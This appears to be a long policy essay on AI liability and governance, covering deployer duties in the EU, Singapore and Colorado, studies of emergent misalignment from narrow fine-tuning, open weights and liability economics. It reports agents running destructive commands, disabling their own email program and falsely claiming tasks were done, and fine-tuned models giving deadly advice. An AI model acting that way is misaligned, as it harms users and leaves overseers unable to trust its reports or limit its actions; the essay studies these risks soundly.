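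A business that uses an agent to handle all its complaints may have no staff left to answer them if the agent has to be stopped. It needs to decide beforehand who can switch the agent off and how the work will continue. It should also report problems with the agent to the developer. If fifty retailers each catch the same agent in one lie, each may dismiss it as a fluke, but a developer that heard from all fifty would probably look for a fault in the model.

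### European, Singaporean and Colorado rules

Most of the EU's deployer duties are in Article 26 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. Singapore's framework is voluntary and covers any organisation deploying agents. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Colorado's law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people.

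| Duty | EU Article 26 | Singapore's framework | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary, launched January 2026 | Enacted, starts 1 January 2027 |
| Choose suitable uses | Follow the provider's instructions | Weigh how serious and how likely a failure is | None |
| Limit access | Only as the instructions require | Minimum tools and data for the task | None |
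| Keep records | System logs for at least six months | Logs of the agent's actions | Records showing compliance, for three years |
| Supervise | Trained staff with authority and support | Approval of risky actions, audits of the approvers | Human review if a person asks after an adverse decision |
| Stop | Suspend use if the system may present a risk | Procedures for taking agents offline | None |
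| Report failures | Tell the provider and the authorities | Staff report problems internally | None, but the person affected gets an explanation |

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that postponed these EU duties, left the wording of Article 26 unchanged. The European Union attributed the delay to a lack of technical standards and national authorities. The later date, August 2028, applies to AI in regulated products. In the meantime, deployers have a weaker duty to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning their ability to understand and use AI. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that this duty already applies, but under the amended text companies need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

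Of the three, Article 26 has the strictest rule on when a deployer must stop using a system. A deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. "Risk" here means a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An agent that cheated a company's suppliers might not meet that definition, even if it was obviously misaligned.

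Colorado's law has changed the most. The version passed in 2024 would have required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Legislators dropped that duty before it took effect, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new version to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 because the new version replaces rules on companies' internal governance with consumer notices and rights.

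Even these duties may take effect without enforcement. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that xAI will ask a court to block the law only after the state finishes writing its detailed rules, and that the court has paused enforcement until 14 days after it rules on that request.

### Duties that reach misalignment

A duty helps against misalignment if carrying it out would expose or limit bad behaviour, whatever the cause. Supervision, logging, suspension and incident reporting all do this. Limits on access do too, so their absence from Article 26 is a weakness when the system is an agent. The European Union lists "unpredictable model behaviour" alongside bias among the risks that the Act's high-risk requirements address, so the drafters evidently meant to cover more than discrimination.

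Other duties have little to do with misalignment. Article 26 requires deployers to use representative input data where they control it, which helps prevent unfair or inaccurate results, but an agent that lies to meet a sales target would still lie if the data were perfect. Deployers must also tell workers that an AI system will assess them, which respects the workers' interests but does not improve the system's behavior.

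Suppose an employer tells its hiring agent to fill vacancies faster, and the agent starts rejecting everyone whose references arrive slowly. The employer didn't ask for this, and it may not disadvantage any group that discrimination law protects. Under Colorado's law, each rejected applicant would get an explanation within 30 days and could ask for a human review, but only where a review is "commercially reasonable". The law sensibly requires the reviewer to be trained, look at the underlying evidence, have the power to override the decision, and not simply defer to the system.

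A good reviewer might well reverse a single rejection, but the law does not require the employer to look for a pattern across all the rejections or to switch the agent off. Article 26 of the EU AI Act would require the employer to monitor the agent, which would give the employer a better chance of noticing a pattern. Singapore's framework would go further by having the employer consider, before the agent started, whether it should be able to reject anyone without approval.

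### An experiment on values built into a model

A deployer can write new instructions, but the model may not follow them if they conflict with its training. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested how far a business can move a model's recommendations away from the values its vendor trained into it. The title refers to the range of recommendations a model can realistically give after that training.

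The experiment used 20 business dilemmas, each with two options, one of which matched the principles that vendors publish for their models. In one dilemma, food contamination is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor the problem or halt production to find the source. Halting production is the option that matches the principles. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, imminent bankruptcy and competition, for a total of 4,000 answers per model.

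Park counted a "reversal" when a model favoured the vendor's option under neutral wording but chose the other option most of the time under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas in which it initially favoured the vendor's option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
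| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

Neither commercial model reversed on any dilemma about physical safety or honesty. They differed most on harm to third parties, where GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%.

The paper also calculates how hard a reversal is. If a model picks an option with probability *p*, bringing that probability down to 50% requires a shift of at least ½ ln(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))), measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. This minimum is 0.51 when *p* is 90%, 1.61 when it is 99% and 2.76 when it is 99.9%. If the vendor's training allows only a smaller shift, no instruction can reverse the recommendation. Outsiders can only infer that limit from the model's answers.

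In a further test, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. After training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers 42%. The training changed which group the model favoured most often, but its rankings were still almost as far from equal treatment as before.

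Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, which is more than the experiment shows. Each pressure was a short piece of context, and the prompts were deliberately simple. A real business could write a detailed policy, explain its reasons and supply supporting documents, but Park tested none of these. The comparison between the two Llamas also exaggerates the effect of training. In the dilemmas where the untrained version favoured the vendor's option, it chose that option only 58% of the time on average, so a small shift was enough to change the result.

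The developer intended this rigidity, so it isn't misalignment in the sense used here either. Many people would be glad that a model won't recommend shipping increasingly contaminated food when profits are down. Still, the experiment is decent evidence that a deployer who dislikes a model's priorities may find it easier to switch models than to change those priorities. That choice matters because GPT and Claude differ.

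The study recommends testing models before buying them and again after each update. The retailer could give several models the same warranty target and count how often each one lies. This test would be fairly cheap, and the retailer can run it better than the developer, which doesn't know the target.

### Agents with few restrictions

Deployers can also make poor use of the control they have. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents on isolated machines and let twenty AI researchers use them and try to break them for two weeks. The agents had email, chat and lasting memory, and could run any command on their own machines. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

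The researchers describe eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used up computing resources without limit. One agent, trying to keep a secret, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program and did not reliably check that the secret was gone. Some attacks failed, including an attempt to get an agent to help forge an email's sender.

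When an agent obeys a malicious stranger, the problem is mainly misuse. Disabling the email program is a better example of misalignment, because the agent pursued an acceptable goal in a way its owner would be unlikely to approve of.

The study's agents had far more freedom than a careful business would allow. They had no restrictions on their tools and could rewrite their own operating instructions. They ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that IMDA advises against using unmodified for sensitive data or financial transactions. Ordinary limits on access might have prevented several of the failures, which supports placing duties on deployers. But the study was designed to find failures rather than measure how often they occur, so it doesn't show how much deployers' precautions would achieve.

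In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. Even a careful deployer would have missed the failure if its supervisors relied on the agent's reports. Deployers therefore need logs from the systems the agent acts on, such as the email server or the payment system, as well as the agent's own account of its work.

### The limits of human supervision

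Suppose the retailer's agent proposes 600 refunds and replies a day. An employee who spent one minute checking each would need ten hours. If the retailer required approval only for the 30 that would be hard or impossible to reverse, the employee could spend five minutes on each and finish in two and a half hours. The other 570 would go ahead unchecked, so the retailer would have to rely on access limits and later audits. IMDA accepts this trade-off, calling continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

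Even an employee who reviews only 30 of the agent's proposals a day may stop checking them carefully. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the employee will see a harmful one about every 33 working days, and by then approval will be a habit. This tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable is called automation bias. Improving the agent can make this bias worse, because a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking.

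Singapore's framework suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. Someone who approves every request in four seconds probably isn't reading them. A low override rate is harder to interpret, since it could mean the reviewer is careless or the agent is very good. A deployer could check whether reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a harmful request and seeing whether anyone stops it.

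### Professionals who choose their tools

Supervision might work better when the supervisor is an expert. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Congress has not passed. It would protect a developer from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and the specification of the model's intended behaviour, and tell professionals about known limitations and failure modes. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

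The argument for the bill is that a patient hires a doctor, not a language model. The doctor has the training to judge the tool, can decline to use it, could lose their licence and usually has insurance. The developer knows nothing about the patient. If it could be sued over every diagnosis, it might withhold a useful tool from medicine. Under the bill, professionals would also get information that many developers don't now provide.

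This argument is persuasive when the professional can check the work quickly. A lawyer can look up the cases in a draft in a few minutes, and deserves the blame for filing invented ones without checking. The argument is much less persuasive when checking takes as long as doing the work. Suppose a doctor asks a model to summarise a 300-page medical record, and the model leaves out a dangerous drug reaction because its training rewarded short summaries. The doctor could have caught the omission only by reading all 300 pages, which the summary was meant to avoid.

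In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had given them little chance to keep up the skills they needed.

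Elish's argument excuses professionals only to the extent that they lacked real control, and the RISE Act would largely presume control from their qualifications. The required disclosures would help with failures the developer knows about, but misalignment may be discovered only after it has hurt someone. A developer that had merely been careless in looking for misalignment could keep its protection.

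The bill is also often wrong to treat the professional as the person who chooses the tool. A hospital usually buys the software, sets it up and decides how many records each doctor must get through in a day. Its contract with the developer may settle who bears the loss, but the doctor probably had no part in negotiating it. Article 26 deals with this better by requiring the organisation to give the people who oversee the system training, authority and support. A doctor who has ten minutes to check a 300-page record does not have that support, whatever the hospital's policy on human oversight.

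## Where the developer's responsibility ends

A hospital that buys a model to summarise medical records and uses it as sold is a deployer. If it trains the model further on its own records, it starts making decisions a developer normally makes, and if it changes the model enough, the law may treat it as a developer. A change large enough to pass the developer's legal role to whoever made it is called a substantial modification.

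If a small change to a model is enough to shift responsibility from its developer to whoever made the change, a dentist who fine-tunes a model to answer patients' emails might have to test and document it as an AI lab would. But if only large changes shift responsibility, developers remain responsible for modified versions of their models that they have never seen.

### The rules on modification

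The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out when a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. This happens if the company puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale, and if it affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose that the assessment covered. The rule will apply along with the other high-risk duties.

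*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then adds staff performance reviews and video analysis and uses the system to decide promotions, which is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would be one if the retailer only retrained the system on last year's applications, or lowered the shortlist cut-off using a setting the vendor supplied. Much depends on how many future changes the vendor described in its original assessment.

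A general-purpose system usually has no such assessment to compare against, so its purpose matters more. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the model's weights.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the new provider generally has to document only what it changed, unless the original model posed a systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Its guidelines are not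 binding and do not apply to liability law.

The AI LEAD Act, a liability bill before the U.S. Congress, defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change by a deployer that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated when the product left its control. The change must also alter the product's purpose, function, design or manner of use. A deployer that makes such a change is liable as a developer would be. The original developer escapes strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by the modification.

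The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Under the bill, the developer of a frontier model stops being its manufacturer only if the developer can prove that someone else changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change was the proximate cause of the harm (a cause direct enough for the law to count). Routine fine-tuning never qualifies, and neither does any modification that the developer should have known releasing the model would enable.

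### Narrow training with broad effects

These rules are hardest to apply when a small change has a large effect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the request had not asked for. The resulting model behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity.

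The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if another model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The rate was 20% on eight questions that they chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. It was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

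Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes did not show it either, although *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the teaching context removed most of it. The code was just as flawed in the teaching version, so the cause seems to be what the examples imply about the intentions of whoever wrote them.

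*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, then reported the same effect in models trained on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for a business checking its own data because it is likely to miss subtle mistakes. The paper also reported that training on 200 good examples could reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code.

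Later work suggests the effect is less reliable. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The misalignment tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment was very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once.

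Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets, with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice. Models with similar overall misalignment rates could misbehave in very different ways. A business that knows only its model's overall rate therefore doesn't know which behaviours to guard against.

Most of these experiments used data that researchers had made bad on purpose. With ordinary human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. But another paper titled *Position*, on standards of evidence in misalignment research, reports that 54 of a model's 918 coherent answers (5.88%) counted as misaligned after it was fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic preferences. The risk to an innocent business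 is probably small, but choosing data carefully may not remove that risk.

### An innocent business under each rule

Suppose a small software company wants a model that writes code in its house style. It uses a large developer's fine-tuning service to train a model on 6,000 samples of its old code, without noticing that many contain security flaws. The company also uses the model to answer customers' questions. A customer asks how to restart a faulty router, and the model tells him to open the power supply while it is plugged in. He suffers a severe electric shock. The model would not have given that answer before the fine-tuning.

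| Rule | What matters most | Who has the developer's role |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 25 | Whether the system is high-risk and the provider planned for the change | No transfer, because the assistant is not high-risk |
| Commission guidelines | Computing power used for the change | The original developer |
| AI LEAD Act | Whether the developer authorised or anticipated the change | The original developer, which sold the fine-tuning service |
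| Future of Life Institute bill | Whether the effect was foreseeable and caused the harm | The original developer, unless it proves the exception |

Article 25 would matter if the company had instead fine-tuned an approved hiring system and set off the same effect. The company would probably become the provider, because nobody had planned for the change and it made the system less reliable. It would then need a new conformity assessment but wouldn't know this, because it would think it had only taught the system some company habits.

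Computing power is the clearest test. If each example contains 500 word fragments, the company trained the model on 3 million fragments. A model originally trained on 15 trillion fragments would need further training on 5 trillion to reach the one-third threshold, about 1.7 million times as many as the company used. The number of weights makes no difference because it affects the computing power used in the original and further training equally.

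The company is therefore far below the threshold at which it would become the model's provider. The European Commission justifies this threshold partly by arguing that an original developer cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change systemic risk. Emergent misalignment weakens that argument because it suggests that the effects of some smaller modifications are also unpredictable. The amount of computing power indicates fairly well how much new data a company has used, and so how much it should document, but it is a poor measure of whether the model has become dangerous.

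Under a pure foreseeability test, who is responsible depends on the date. Before 2025, hardly anyone would have predicted that flawed code could lead to deadly advice about routers. OpenAI's own researchers have since published on the effect, so a large developer can no longer easily call it unforeseeable. Responsibility would therefore have moved from the company back to the developer because of a research paper, although the company had done nothing differently. Before then, the company would have taken on the developer's role even though it was no better able to foresee the harm.

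The two American texts also differ on what the developer must foresee. Under the AI LEAD Act, it is the change to the model, so a developer that sells fine-tuning has authorised the change, however surprising the result. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, it is the effect of the change, but the exclusion for routine fine-tuning would often decide a case before that question arose. The bill doesn't define "routine". Training on a few thousand examples from a company's archive is common enough that a court would probably consider it routine.

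Causation is harder to assign. In one sense the company's fine-tuning plainly caused the injury, and the developer could show this by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on corrected code and comparing the answers. But the original training also contributed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning amplified features linked to deception and manipulation in four open-weight models. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of the features that controlled the misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

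On that evidence, fine-tuning can be the proximate cause of the harm without being its only cause. The developer would then lose the AI LEAD Act's defence, which requires the modification to be the sole cause. A rule based on proximate cause alone might have released the developer from liability. But it would be unfair to fault the developer simply for not removing villains from the pre-training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of four pre-training data mixtures in which models from all four showed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, including those that started out least misaligned.

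Even if the law still treats the company as the model's developer, the injured customer may not win. The AI LEAD Act imposes strict liability only if the product was defective when the developer sold or distributed it, and the version that gave the bad advice did not exist then. The customer would have to argue that the original was defective because later changes could so easily make it give bad advice.

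Wherever the developer's responsibility ends, somebody should retest a model after fine-tuning, using questions unrelated to the new data. If 6% of its answers are misaligned, 50 answers give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a rate of 1%, the same chance takes about 300 answers. A small company can manage that, and expecting it to run a test is fairer than expecting it to predict emergent misalignment. A developer that sells fine-tuning could run the same test automatically for every customer, which would probably be cheaper still. The test would not catch everything. Domingues and colleagues note that some attempted fixes only hide the problem until a particular context brings it out.

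### Openly released weights

The developer in this example runs the fine-tuning service, so it can inspect the company's data, monitor the new model and switch it off. If it had published the weights and the company had downloaded them, the developer could do none of this. It would also struggle to prove what caused the injury, because the training data would never have left the company.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU law may exempt the provider of an open model from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from giving information to companies that build on the model. The licence must be free and open-source, the provider must not make money from the model, and the weights must be public. Models with systemic risk don't qualify. The exemption saves small research groups a lot of paperwork, but a business that downloads a model without a contract or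 support line may need that information more than a paying customer does.

The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, has proposed holding developers responsible for models that others have altered. Its product liability bill treats a developer that releases weights as a manufacturer. The bill's exception for altered models would seldom protect the developer, because releasing weights so obviously enables fine-tuning. Separately, the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes making the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of the model for five years after release. The harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, so the router accident would not count.

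Under the AI LEAD Act, the most open developers could find it hardest to blame a modification, because a licence that lets anyone change a model in any way arguably authorises every change. A developer whose licence prohibited a long list of changes might do better in court, even if nobody read the list.

Supporters of continuing responsibility can point out that the developer chooses to release the model and cannot undo the release. Before release, the developer can test how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards, which the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would have courts consider. The person who later alters the model may be anonymous or have no money. If responsibility ended at release, a company with a dangerous model could escape liability by giving it away.

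The case for ending the developer's responsibility at release is that the developer no longer controls the model, may earn nothing from it and cannot know how many altered versions exist. If developers were liable for all of them, many would probably stop releasing weights. That would hurt safety research, because Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues, and Vetter and colleagues all relied on open models, and outsiders cannot examine the inside of a model they can reach only through a company's servers. People who alter models might also take less care if someone else were liable for the harm.

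The stronger position is to hold developers responsible for the decision to release a model, judged by what competent testing would have revealed at the time. They would be responsible for a model whose safeguards disappeared after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, but not for one that someone corrupted with a technique invented three years after release. A five-year limit on this responsibility is crude, since downloaded copies don't expire, but it would at least give developers and insurers an end date.

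### Information down and up the chain

Any test based on what a party could foresee depends on what others have told that party. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that developers tell deployers about intended uses, and that deployers report back on how they have refined a system and what effects it has had.

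Even the one-third rule depends on disclosure, because a company must know how much computing power went into the original model. If it can neither find out nor estimate the figure, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. If a model without systemic risk took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, the threshold would normally be 3 × 10^24, but a company that can't find out or estimate the training figure must use one about 90 times lower. The company could therefore become a provider because the developer withheld the figure.

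When another company takes over the role of provider, the 2026 amendments to Article 25 require the original provider to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system was not to become high-risk. The duty also comes too late for a company that needs a warning before it starts fine-tuning, and it would not have helped the software company, whose assistant was not high-risk. That company needed to know which kinds of data had made the model misbehave, how long it could safely train and what to test afterwards.

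The developer needs to know roughly what data its customers trained the model on, how the model's behaviour changed and what went wrong. It could then see, for example, that every customer reporting dangerous answers had trained on old code.

Long supply chains make this difficult. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a second CERRE paper, Schnurr (2026) notes that the provider of a hiring tool may not know whose model is inside a system it bought, and the model's developer may not know that the model is used for hiring. Suppliers could each report directly to the final provider, or each could pass information to the next company in the chain. Schnurr prefers the second option because it follows existing contracts. Schnurr would also limit the AI Act's duties to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Apple and Microsoft, both CERRE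 members, supported or contributed to the project but are not responsible for its conclusions.

Passing information from one contracting party to the next is practical, but a warning can get lost at each step, and the original developer may have no obligation to the final provider. With downloaded weights, there may be no contract beyond the licence. The developer then has to put warnings in public documentation and receive incident reports through a public channel.

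Developers also worry about trade secrets. Schnurr suggests publishing general information, sharing test results under confidentiality agreements, and showing the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. Warnings about emergent misalignment should rarely need such protection, since telling customers that training on flawed code can make a model dangerous reveals little to rivals.

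Some changes need reporting even though they aren't substantial modifications. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score surgical patients' risk and another, from a different vendor, to monitor them on the ward. The second system uses those scores to set its alarms. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The monitoring system now receives scores that differ from those its vendor tested it with, and may miss a patient who is getting worse. Nobody's legal role has changed, but the second vendor needs to hear about the update before the hospital installs it.

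## Duties of regulators

The hospital's second vendor will hear about that update only if somebody has required the first vendor to report it. Companies that deal with each other can require this by contract, but those that don't usually need a regulator to require it. Regulators cost money and make mistakes, however. A patient whom the monitoring system fails can already sue, and if fear of lawsuits made companies careful enough, a regulator would add little.

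### When lawsuits are enough

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits and safety rules as ways to prevent accidents. The comparison, which a law journal published in 1984, depends on four conditions:

- whether officials or companies know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether a company that did harm would actually face a lawsuit
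- how much each system costs to run.

Shavell thought that societies mostly choose sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating large dangers to health and the environment.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives a formula for a company that might not be sued for the harm it causes, or might not own enough to pay for it. The company spends *x* on safety, which leaves a chance *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of spending for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company that fears only lawsuits instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that anyone sues and *y* is the value of everything the company owns.

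Suppose, with invented figures, that a misaligned model could do $10 billion of damage, and that the chance of this is $1 million divided by what the developer spends on safety. If the developer spends $100 million, the chance is 1%.

| Developer's position | Expected payout after an accident | Safety spending it would choose | Chance of an accident | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
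| Can pay in full, certain to face a suit | $10 billion | $100 million | 1% | $200 million |
| Owns only $2.5 billion, certain to face a suit | $2.5 billion | $50 million | 2% | $250 million |
| Owns only $2.5 billion, one chance in four of a suit | $625 million | $25 million | 4% | $425 million |

A regulator could order the developer to spend $100 million, regardless of its assets, but officials would have to know that this is the right amount. If one developer's model could do $1.6 billion of damage and another's $18.4 billion, the best amounts are $40 million and about $136 million. Officials who know only the average damage would require $100 million from both, which is too much for the first and too little for the second.

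Shavell's solution is usually to combine regulation with liability. The rule sets a minimum level of safety spending, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous company above it, so officials can set the minimum lower than they otherwise would. This works only if that company has enough assets to lose. A developer with $2.5 billion would spend at most $50 million for fear of lawsuits, so if a rule required $100 million, the threat of lawsuits would not make it spend more.

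### Misaligned models under Shavell's conditions

Developers know far more than officials about how they trained their models. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives this as a main reason to put lawsuits first. Nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable model safe, so officials can't write the method into a rule, but a developer that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to look for a method. Weil thinks only strict liability has this effect, because negligence law requires only established precautions.

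Developers also have incomplete information, however, because each sees only its own accidents, while a regulator that collects reports sees those of all developers. In Shavell's model, a rule can correct the mistake if companies underestimate a danger they all share and officials know better.

The case for lawsuits is weakest when a company cannot pay. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that damages cannot give a company a financial reason to prevent harm beyond what the company is worth. Weil would address this by making developers pay for near misses. In Weil's example, an AI system tricks 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive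 another $20 million in punitive damages.

This method is clever, but courts would find it hard to adopt. The extra award is 200 times the victim's loss, and Weil acknowledges that judges dislike large multiples and normally require malice or recklessness. The method also depends on near misses, and Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that it fails for dangers that give no warning. A misaligned model able to hide its aims until it could do great damage would be such a danger.

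Even when there was a clear warning, a victim that stays on good terms with the developer, like Hugging Face, may not sue, and without a lawsuit a court can't award punitive damages.

Two other proposals deal with defendants who can't pay. Weil would have legislators require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough capital to cover itself, couldn't deploy the model. A proposal in Lawfare, an online journal of law and security, would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not cover. That would give each developer a reason to watch the others, but careful developers might have to pay for a disaster caused by a careless rival. Under either proposal, an authority would still have to decide who must take part and collect the money.

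Many victims will also have trouble suing. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank password, and she never learns that AI was involved. Other victims lose too little to justify a lawsuit. If the furniture retailer's agent tricked 50,000 customers into buying an $80 warranty, they would lose $4 million in total, but few people hire a lawyer over $80. A consumer protection agency could bring one case for all of them.

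Courts cost little until someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. A regulator can still afford to inspect every developer of frontier models, because only a handful of companies train them. Inspecting every shop that uses an AI sales agent would cost too much, so lawsuits and customer complaints are more useful for deployers.

Another argument for rules applies when either of two companies could have prevented the harm. In an economic model co-written by Nuno Garoupa, a law professor at the University of Illinois, neither party knows what precautions would cost the other, so neither can predict whom a court will hold liable. Each party's care also lowers the other's risk of liability, and both end up taking too little care. A rule that specifies what each company must do avoids the problem.

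### Bessent's case for liability

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who prefers lawsuits to new rules, told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to ensure that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted by Stanciuc). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, takes the same view. Eastland reports that President Trump has gone further, saying the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

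Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes a decent argument for liability, which is that a company that expects to pay damages will look for risks and build protections before release. Courts can also judge each accident on its facts, while a detailed technical rule may be out of date within a year.

But Bessent relies on existing law, and even Weil, probably the leading academic advocate of AI liability, wants that law changed. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models, or whether users share that responsibility. Companies are unlikely to take the right amount of care in response to a liability that no court has defined.

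Courts could eventually define it, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim can take years, occasionally decades, to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before a judge gives any useful guidance. Weil accepts this objection and wants legislators to set the liability rules in advance. Both sides of that academic debate therefore want new legislation, which Bessent's position is supposed to make unnecessary.

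Some critics think Bessent simply wants less oversight. The Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to Chairman Tim Scott re AI Hearing*, which calls for Bessent to testify, accuses him of giving leading AI companies "a free pass". The accusation is unfair to the liability argument, since large damages are not a free pass, but the worry is reasonable if plaintiffs cannot win those damages.

Regulators can also make lawsuits work better by setting safety rules and requiring incident reports. Courts treat a breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, and an incident report may be the only record a victim can get.

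### What a regulator does

Regulators have to define what counts as an adequate precaution. After the incidents of 2026, for example, a useful standard would require someone other than the person who set up a test environment to check it for routes to the internet. In October, three federal bodies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

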